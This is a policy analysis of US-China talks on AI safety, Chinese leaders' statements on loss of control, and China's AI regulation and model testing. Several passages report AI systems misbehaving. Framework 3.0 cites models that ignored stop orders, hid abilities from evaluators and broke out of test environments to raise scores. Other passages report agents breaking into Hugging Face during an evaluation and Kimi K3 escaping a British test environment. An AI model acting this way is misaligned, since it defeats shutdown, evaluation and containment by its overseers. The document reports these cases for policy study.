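China's record with earlier hotlines is better evidence for the skeptics. The United States and China set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) and *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) together describe one reported success and four failures.

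| Date | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered |
| 2001 | Collision of American and Chinese military aircraft near Hainan | Calls on the same hotline went unanswered |
| 2020 | Chinese fears of a surprise American attack | The top American general reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart |
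| August 2022 | Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives | China left the military line dormant and canceled other military talks |
| February 2023 | American downing of a suspected Chinese spy balloon | China left the military line dormant and declined a call from the US defense secretary |

The balloon case shows China's reasoning. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down the balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, the South China Morning Post reported. The Chinese defense ministry later said it had refused because the "irresponsible" American action had not created "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023). So the ministry treated a crisis call as a courtesy that the Americans had forfeited, when both militaries most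 needed it. Xi did not agree to resume high-level military contacts until November 2023, according to the United States Institute of Peace.

Elmgren and Koh, who study AI policy at a Washington think tank, add that China has previously sought concessions before joining such mechanisms. They think it would have less reason to seek them if both governments felt equally threatened, because both would then want the channel. The 2020 case fits that view, since the Chinese military was the side that feared an attack and it reportedly took the call. In the four failures, Beijing was angry about something the Americans had done.

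Regular meetings may be easier to sustain than emergency calls. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite the two militaries' agreement to consult on maritime safety as a model, and argue that such talks survive when they are frequent, narrow and useful to both sides. But even those meetings had lapsed for a time. The White House welcomed their resumption in its account of the Lima summit.

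### What Washington could learn by talking

Sheehan argues that American officials can learn from talks without trusting their Chinese counterparts. Chinese officials prove nothing by saying they take a danger "very seriously", but a detailed conversation often reveals whether they have thought hard about it and worked on safeguards. The Americans would come away with a better idea of what the other side understands, even if its intentions stayed uncertain.

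The Geneva talks were informative by this standard, because the Americans heard how little weight the Chinese delegation gave to runaway AI. Remler, who attended as the State Department's head of AI policy, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as its officials claim. This points to a limit of Sheehan's method, since an official who understands a danger can easily pretend not to, even though one who has never studied it will find it hard to fake a detailed answer.

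Former officials also defend talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talks give Washington "visibility" into where Chinese AI is going, including weaknesses the United States might exploit (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can likewise see talks as a way to learn about American AI, which is what Blumenthal fears.

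Singer and Sheehan would handle this by limiting what the two sides share. Singer would let them compare how they organize red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. He would not let them share specialized biological knowledge or the prompts that draw out sensitive information. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

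### The same suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials suspect Washington of using safety talks to win concessions, as skeptics say Beijing does. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". After the Geneva talks, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

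McGuire's plan is very close to what Beijing accuses Washington of wanting. According to Domino Theory, he told Politico that a larger lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

Open-weight models could cause a similar dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington used safety talks to press China to restrict such models, the Chinese would see this as a "backdoor" attempt to hold back their industry, since almost all their models are open. The two writers want export controls kept out of the talks, but they also don't want Washington to use them to limit Chinese capabilities.

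### Conduct that would count for or against the skeptics

More complaints about export controls would be weak evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to win concessions, because Chinese officials would complain whether or not they cared about safety. Another promise that required Beijing to give up as little as the nuclear one did would do little to disprove that view.

The skeptics would have a stronger case if Chinese officials refused to discuss testing or incidents until Washington relaxed its chip controls, or if they asked for details that would help Chinese companies build models rather than test them. Their case would also be stronger if Beijing again sent a delegation that could not answer technical questions, shut an AI channel over a dispute about Taiwan, or concealed a dangerous incident that affected the United States.

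The best evidence against this view would be Chinese conduct that hurt Beijing's own interests and won no concession in return. Beijing could warn Washington about an embarrassing accident at a Chinese laboratory before the Americans found out, or make a company hold back an open-weight model that had failed a safety test. It could also keep regular meetings of AI experts going after the next round of American controls. Xi did not call off the Shenzhen summit over the new American rule on rented chips, but that is weaker evidence because a summit also deals with trade and Taiwan.

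## What Chinese leaders and their advisers say about losing control of AI

The Chinese delegates in Geneva reportedly dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry in May 2024. On 17 July 2026, Xi himself called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai (official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*; Xi, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI.

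China's leaders have now mentioned the danger, but it is harder to tell what Xi meant by the phrase and how much he would do about the danger.

### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong*. In December 2025 Li Qiang, a military lawyer who shares the premier's name, wrote an entry on it for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from Tsinghua University's security center, CISS. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he proposed that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

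The first half of that definition is so broad that a delivery robot taking a wrong turn would meet it. The second half is closer to what English-speaking researchers usually mean.

Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps organize or plan its operations. It has "effective control" of particular acts only if it ordered them directly. Someone who sets a goal for an AI agent and lets it choose its own steps might have overall control of the agent without effective control of what it does.

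Official texts use *shikong* (loss of control) just as loosely. China's most influential AI standards body released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In one passage that Li quotes, the drafters warn that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. In another, they use *shikong* for a case in which terrorists learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even though the model there has done exactly what its user asked.

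English usage is not much more consistent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing group Apollo Research, plots 12 scenarios from the literature and sorts them into three degrees: deviation, "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control.

On 30 January 2026 Xi told the Politburo that China should prepare for new risks such as technology getting out of control, ethical lapses and data abuse, according to the full Chinese text of the speech. Technology getting out of control could mean several things, each calling for a different response. If he meant technical failure, the remedy is better engineering. If he meant misuse, China needs to monitor who gets access to the technology. If he meant social disorder, officials might slow the release of new products until regulations are in place. If he meant AI systems that escape their operators' control, someone has to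 limit what those systems can do before they are switched on.

The setting suggests that Xi meant his words broadly. He was speaking about "future industries", and the fields he listed included quantum technology, nuclear fusion and sixth-generation mobile networks. The risks of fusion include serious plant failures, but not a plant evading the people who run it.

Xi was more specific in Shanghai. He asked governments to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and also to keep AI "always under human control", so by control he apparently meant more than preventing misuse. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. Arcesati thinks this may mean he worries about flaws in the design of the models themselves, but she sees no clear evidence that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment.

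The related word *kekong*, "controllable", causes similar confusion. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Here the word means not dependent on foreign suppliers. Later in the same summary, Xi uses it in a different sense when he says he wants AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

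"Control" also has a political meaning. To a censor, a chatbot that criticizes the Party is out of control even if it works as its engineers intended. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University concluded from four Chinese texts that risk management came first, particularly for undesirable content and other threats to the regime (Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, 2024). Wang finds that the Party's information controls are built into Chinese models.

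### Xi's words at home and abroad

Xi had good reason to sound responsible in Shanghai, where he was launching WAICO and hoping to attract members. His remarks to Chinese officials and scientists are a better test of whether the concern he expressed there was sincere.

| Date | Audience | What Xi said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | The Politburo | AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
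| 30 January 2026 | The Politburo | New risks include technology getting out of control |
| 8 July 2026 | Chinese scientists | The "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies is increasingly apparent |
| 17 July 2026 | Chinese and foreign guests in Shanghai | Governments should "forestall loss of control" |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump, at the White House | "AI must be kept under human control" |

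The last entry comes from the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, which Stan (2026) quotes in *‘Always under human control’*. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

In the first four cases Xi asked for the same remedies: systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. So he told his guests in Shanghai roughly what he had been telling the Party for 15 months, which is fairly good evidence that he did not invent the concern for a foreign audience.

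Xi gave risk more prominence in Shanghai, where it was the second of his four points. In January it came in the last of five points. In the speech to scientists it was the last of six, after research funding and the evaluation of academics, according to *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* from Tracking People's Daily. The comparison is a little unfair, because both domestic speeches covered much more than AI.

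The January phrase also did not become public until 1 June, when the Party journal *Qiushi* published the full text of the speech. In the state news agency's earlier summary, which CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". Editors may have cut the phrase from the summary to save space, or someone may have strengthened the speech's wording before publication. Either way, Party members could read about technology getting out of control more than six weeks before Xi spoke in Shanghai.

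They could also easily miss it. Xi's speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), is mostly about helping new industries grow. On the day it came out, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, published an article about it in *People's Daily*. The article, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026), began with Xi's call for continual breakthroughs.

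Even so, Xi's language has become more urgent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes how his tone had shifted by 10 July from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to mention safety dutifully or leave it to the end of a speech. She thinks they treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that Chinese companies are near the frontier, Beijing needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic.

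### The premier, a vice premier and the diplomats

With one exception, other senior officials have been less specific than Xi. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collected many of their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted "robust rules" agreed under the United Nations. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". Ding was talking about rivalry between states and Li about institutions, and neither described an AI system that its operators could not stop.

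The earliest of these statements is the exception. On 18 July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries should prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He also wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi used a milder version of the image in Shanghai, where he spoke of a "fine steed" galloping with "both speed and stability"; in his version, the rider controls the horse so that it can go fast.

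Zhang gave his public warning about uncontrolled AI ten months before the Geneva talks. If the American accounts of those talks are right, Chinese diplomats dismissed the subject when Americans raised it there in private. These were different diplomats, and they were angry about chips, but the contrast is still a good reason not to infer Beijing's negotiating position from its speeches.

MIRI's collection also shows how selective quotation can make China sound keener to cooperate. MIRI quotes Xi's call in Shanghai to keep AI under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. MIRI also quotes Xiao Qian's 2025 appeal for the two countries to address "existential risks". By May 2026 she was calling a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommending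 narrow technical exchanges instead, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Selective quotation could also make China look reckless. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi spoke mostly about chips, data, talent and winning "superiority" in AI, and someone could quote those parts accurately but leave out the paragraph on risk.

Ministries tend to talk about the dangers they already handle. Ji reports in *China vows stricter AI safeguards as OpenClaw sparks security fears* that Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, named security and compliance as core challenges when Chinese users were rushing to adopt an AI product called OpenClaw. The government's promised response included a new framework for property rights in data. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned about American models attacking Chinese infrastructure.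 Both men have reason to worry about AI even if humans never lose control of it.

### Party media and official think tanks

State newspapers mostly follow the leaders. Just before Trump's visit in May 2026, *People's Daily* listed "increasingly apparent" AI safety risks alongside climate change among the problems China and the United States share. An article can be less focused on danger than its headline suggests. China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026) is an interview with Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, about the development of AI and the potential of the "smart economy".

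*Qiushi* went further on 15 July 2026, two days before Xi's speech, when it published an essay on keeping technology a human tool by "Wen Ping", a pen name for official commentary. Arcesati reads the essay as support for a broad idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power as machines take over more of their thinking. The fear of losing that judgment and power differs from the usual Western fear about AI, because a society could lose control in this sense even if every AI system worked perfectly.

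The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations gave the most direct warning from an official think tank in an essay published on 13 May 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. The institute argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial, information and social security problems, and it cited Anthropic's Mythos as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. Given the timing, it probably had American readers in mind as well as Chinese ones. It also drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, which suggests that it follows the international debate closely.

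Superintelligence is also an acceptable subject to discuss publicly. At the Shanghai conference, on the day of Xi's speech, a center at Fudan University released CGAIG's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026) (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The philosopher Yang Qingfeng led the team that wrote it.

Other Chinese specialists distrust this vocabulary. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS argues that nobody can measure AI's risks the way scientists measure a bomb's blast or global warming, so each power promotes the risks that suit it. In this view, Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models" because these terms make Silicon Valley's companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. The same argument could apply to China, whose officials prefer to talk about unequal access to AI. A self-serving warning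 can also be correct, so the argument reveals little about whether the danger is real.

### Scientists who disagree about the danger

According to MIRI, Andrew Yao, one of the scientists behind CnAISDA, warned in June 2025 that large models would start to mislead people once they were clever enough, and he wanted existential risks taken more seriously. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

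Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who approach AI from public policy and diplomacy, put more stress on cooperation. MIRI writes that Yao, Zeng and Xue have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. But in its only quotation from Xue, from the panel with Sanders, he complains that the world's AI agreements are fragmented. Fu also called for cooperation in Munich in February 2026, though specifically on catastrophic risks.

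Three other prominent scientists accept that AI is dangerous but disagree on other questions, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has predicted since 2015 that AGI will arrive around 2045. He signed the same pause letter as Zeng but later argued for speeding up defenses instead of slowing AI down. His academy has produced little safety research.

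Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has backed his words with more resources. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and ability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram rates SafeWork-R1, a model the laboratory presents as safe by design, less highly because its training does not obviously differ from standard methods.

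Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of the field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control" of machines while their intelligence is still rudimentary. People had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence, he said. He meant that nobody can fully explain or predict the behavior of neural networks, which fits the first half of Li Qiang's definition. At the time, he worried about fraud with faked video but dismissed the risk of AI-made weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

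Some of the Chinese work is confused about how a machine would escape human control. In a 2021 paper on the "uncontrollability of consciousness", Huang and six colleagues sometimes used "consciousness" to mean an efficient way of learning and sometimes to mean whatever makes a system evade its operators. Framework 2.0 likewise treats self-awareness as part of the danger. But a program could copy itself to another computer and resist deletion without being aware of anything, so officials who wait for signs of consciousness might miss the escape.

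Most of the statements Logogram collected are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so it is unlikely that the scientists were performing for foreigners. Some may have wanted to seem farsighted, which Logogram finds most plausible for those whose interest is recent and shallow. Chinese experts also avoid contradicting settled Party policy, though they have considerable freedom until the leaders decide. Wang, writing for Lawfare in June 2026, argues that China's public debate on AI is quiet because of control, not consent. The lack of loud protest is therefore weak evidence that Chinese experts are content.

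### The scientists' dialogues

Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Yao and other senior Chinese scientists together with Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do these things. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and to agree on verifiable red lines.

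The Beijing statement avoids much of the trouble with *shikong* because its signatories named the behavior they wanted to prevent. Two governments could design a test for whether a system can copy itself, even if they could not agree on whether it is "under control". However, the signatories had no authority to make commitments on anyone's behalf.

A second channel, the Track 2 dialogue on AI between Tsinghua's security center and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, deals with vocabulary. The two sides held their 12th round in Munich in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged their definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Li Qiang's entry on loss of control came out of the Chinese side's further work on the glossary and appeared ten months later. It still opens with an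 acknowledgment that the phrase has no agreed meaning in Chinese.

### Whether the advisers reach the leaders

Outside experts advise China's top leaders directly at Politburo study sessions, where they lecture and make recommendations. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture on AI in April 2025. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, gave the one on future industries in January 2026. The official summaries omit their recommendations. The sessions suggest that Xi listens to experts, but they are weaker evidence that he listens to Yao or Zeng, because neither lecturer is among the scientists best known for warning about catastrophe.

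Xi does seem to want officials to understand the technology. In the January speech, he told them not to be like the blind men in the old story, who each touch one part of an elephant.

Framework 2.0 stated in September 2025 that AI must stay "always under human control", and Xi used the same words in Shanghai ten months later. He may have taken the phrase from experts, but Zhang Jun had said something similar in 2023, so it may instead have passed from diplomats to experts. Xi did not mention survival in Shanghai, although the framework's strongest language had described risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity".

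Advisers adjust their tone for Party readers as well. Xue Lan and a colleague at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences began their *People's Daily* article on Xi's Shanghai speech (20 August 2026, reproduced by Fudan University) with China's role as a provider of "international public goods" in AI. Inside the policy community, catastrophe also competes for attention with more immediate worries such as jobs, which Sheehan found had risen sharply among insiders' concerns by early 2026.

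## What China requires of its own AI developers

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that for four years China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome" AI regulations. Trump has described almost the opposite. He told CBS in November that China had no guardrails except that "whatever President Xi says goes", AFP reported. He had earlier told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail" and that "you can do anything in China", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

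Sheehan is right about the amount of regulation, but Trump has a point about frontier risk. Chinese regulators tightly control what a chatbot may tell the public. They do much less to find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or could escape its operators' control, though this began to change in 2026.

### How a company gets a chatbot approved

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. The most important for chatbots is the generative AI regulation of July 2023, which covers models that the public uses. To launch such a model, a company goes through roughly these steps:

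1. It screens its training data for content that breaks China's information rules.
2. It asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive topics. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them.
3. It files the results with the internet regulator, the CAC, and gives officials accounts so that they can test the model themselves. It does not have to hand over the model's weights (its trained parameters).
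4. It waits for the CAC to accept the filing and register the service.
5. After the launch, it labels what the model produces.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Some are visible notices, and others are tags hidden in the file's metadata (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). Users of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, can now see whether a video was made with AI.

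The government leaves many of the details to technical standards, which companies, researchers and officials work out together. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which is linked to the CAC, takes the lead in writing them. Officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They regulate one narrow problem at a time and reuse what worked before. The registration system, for example, began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

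In 2023 the CAC's acceptance amounted to a license. Companies held back models for three to six months, and some gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses of AI. Sheehan said in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, that the process has since become more like registration. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The regulation took effect only in mid-2023, so that comparison exaggerates the change, but companies no longer seem to regard approval as the main obstacle.

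Chinese AI developers spend many working hours on compliance, and Sheehan said that the "overwhelming majority" of that time goes to political and social content. The test questions cover topics ranging from inciting subversion of state power to age discrimination. As of July 2026, the required tests did not cover cyberattacks.

The timing of the tests leaves another gap. A company has to register a model before the public can use it, but the most worrying accidents of 2026 happened before release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A Chinese laboratory could have a similar accident with a model it did not yet have to register.

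In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the US government test powerful models for cybersecurity risks 30 days before release, but only if the company volunteers. The Chinese government can compel its developers to comply, but its requirements mostly concern speech rather than dangerous abilities.

Beijing could close its gap fairly quickly, because companies already know which office to deal with and officials have tested models for years. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the existing filing. The CAC took a first step in July when, as part of a campaign to clean up AI applications, it made the company MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code.

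Officials may not have long to prepare for a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have one by the end of 2026, and IAPS, an American think tank, expects one by February 2027. Sheehan and the technology investor Kevin Xu expect Beijing to delay the public release of such a model while the government, banks and infrastructure operators use it to repair their own systems. This is an informed guess, since no published rule yet requires such a delay.

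### Frontier risk in the governance frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official treatment of frontier risk, and TC260 has published three versions of it under the CAC's guidance. Version 1.0 was released on 9 September 2024 to help carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The Straits Times reported that Version 1.0 already said nobody could rule out a future AI that competed with people for control.

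Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released a year after the first, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. It also discussed open-source models at much greater length and called for a system of AI safety assessment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed that proposal but warned that the science of measuring these risks is immature in China and everywhere else.

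TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026 and no longer discusses disobedient AI only as a future possibility. It cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It also says that AI has started to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction escape human foresight and control. It calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

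This detailed official warning came out on the same day that the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson criticized "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's essay about the same dangers.

Version 3.0 of China's safety framework also calls innovation and development the first priority. It lists other countries' export controls among the security risks to AI, because the controls can cut off supplies of chips and software. In Geneva, American officials took complaints about chips as a change of subject. A Chinese official who made the same complaint today could cite the framework.

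None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law called version 3.0 a guide rather than a mandatory law, but said that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, but it doesn't set a test they must pass before releasing a model.

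Emergency planning is less developed. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and Xi has asked several times for emergency response systems. A standards body has since published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

### The 2026 rules on agents and companions

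On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry published a policy on AI agents. It was China's first attempt to treat agents as a separate subject rather than just another use of language models, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

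Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* describes the document as policy guidance, although some of it sounds mandatory. The government also wants agents to spread quickly. It puts adoption of agents and smart devices at 40% in 2025 and wants more than 90% by 2030, but has not explained how it calculates the figure.

Binding requirements for AI agents may follow. A standards body published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In July standard setters released draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. They had also recently approved work on a mandatory national standard, as MLex reported in *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide,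 mandatory standard* (2026). The Standard quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI as saying it would be the first of its kind in the world.

In the meantime, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and other companies joined a voluntary convention on AI agents on 4 November, led by a research academy under the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures. About half concern security, oversight and users' rights, and the rest aim to connect agents to each other and get more people and factories to use them.

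The rules on companion chatbots, by contrast, have been binding since 15 July, after five agencies issued them in April 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, and require safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The agencies softened several requirements in the final version but banned virtual partners for minors.

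Before the deadline, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off the features that let users create their own characters in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots, as China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories. These rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the response to them shows that Chinese companies will withdraw a popular product when a binding rule makes it too troublesome to keep. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that "you can do anything in China".

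| Document | Date | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Yes | What platforms show their users |
| Rules on deepfakes | January 2023 | Yes | Synthetic images, audio and video |
| Generative AI regulation | July 2023 | Yes | Political and social content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | AI risks in general, including loss of control |
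| Labeling rules | September 2025 | Yes | Marking AI-generated content |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | No | Wider use of agents, with safeguards |
| Rules on companion chatbots | July 2026 | Yes | Emotional dependence and protection of minors |
| Industry convention on agents | November 2026 | No | Wider use of agents, with safeguards |
| National standard on agent safety | In preparation | It will be | Safety of agents |

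The government's rules on political content are binding, but so far it has addressed loss of control mainly in documents that companies don't have to follow. The agent standard could be the first major exception, and a general AI law might be another. In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

### When Beijing tightens and when it loosens

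Singer and Sheehan think Beijing tightens control over AI when it sees Chinese technology as strong, and loosens control to help companies grow when it sees the technology as behind. They divide the history of Chinese AI policy into four periods.

From 2017 to early 2020, Beijing thought it was catching up in AI. It set a goal of leading the world by 2030, invested heavily and regulated very little. From 2020 to late 2022, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy rebounded, growing 8.4% in 2021. Confident that the industry could bear tighter regulation, officials fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and wrote the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

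That confidence ended when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. China's economy grew only 3.1% that year, and new American chip controls looked as if they might cripple Chinese AI. In April 2023 the CAC still proposed requiring developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC dropped or softened many of the demands within three months. The government also put off its plans for a general AI law.

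The fourth period began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025, which restored confidence and led to some controls. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees had to surrender their passports. These measures targeted DeepSeek and were not part of any general AI regulation, so Trump is partly right that the leadership's wishes matter as much as the written rules.

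The theory fits the reversal of 2023 very well. The earlier periods are weaker evidence, since Beijing had few AI rules before 2020 partly because the technology was new. Confidence in technology is also hard to separate from the state of the economy. Singer and Sheehan write that the two moved together until 2025, though by their figures the economy was growing steadily at about 6.5% a year in the first period, when Beijing felt behind. This helps their case, since it suggests that technological confidence mattered more than growth.

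The theory fits the events of 2026 less well. By June, Sheehan thought American companies had regained some of their advantage, citing Mythos as the example. If Beijing loosens its rules when it feels behind, it should have loosened them then. It did soften the companion rules in places, but it also brought them into force, began work on a mandatory standard for agents and published a more alarming safety framework. Chinese leaders may still have felt confident, or the dangers may have become serious enough for them to regulate even though they felt behind.

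McGuire, the former Biden official, hopes that a wider American lead would make Beijing more willing to accept limits on AI. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Beijing might instead respond by relaxing the rules on its own companies, as it did in 2023. However, it was relaxing controls on content then, and it may be less willing to relax controls on models that could attack Chinese networks.

### What safety tests of Chinese models have found

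The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations of extreme risks. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists can measure the dangers that worry American laboratories, but much weaker evidence about what Chinese companies do, because they don't have to run these tests or act on the results.

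Government-linked testers have put less weight on the most extreme risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which led the industry convention on agents, designed a safety benchmark that covers topics such as power-seeking by models. Yet its May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, according to the newsletter ChinAI. In results the academy later included in a report on AI safety, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

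According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the academy accepts that AGI could escape human control but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considers such an escape unlikely in the near future. It takes cyberattacks more seriously. It tested AI models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in attacks.

Outside testers have found similar weaknesses in Moonshot's Kimi models. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. In July, British and American government testers told its successor, Kimi K3, to carry out a simulated network attack, and it did not refuse. In August, K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

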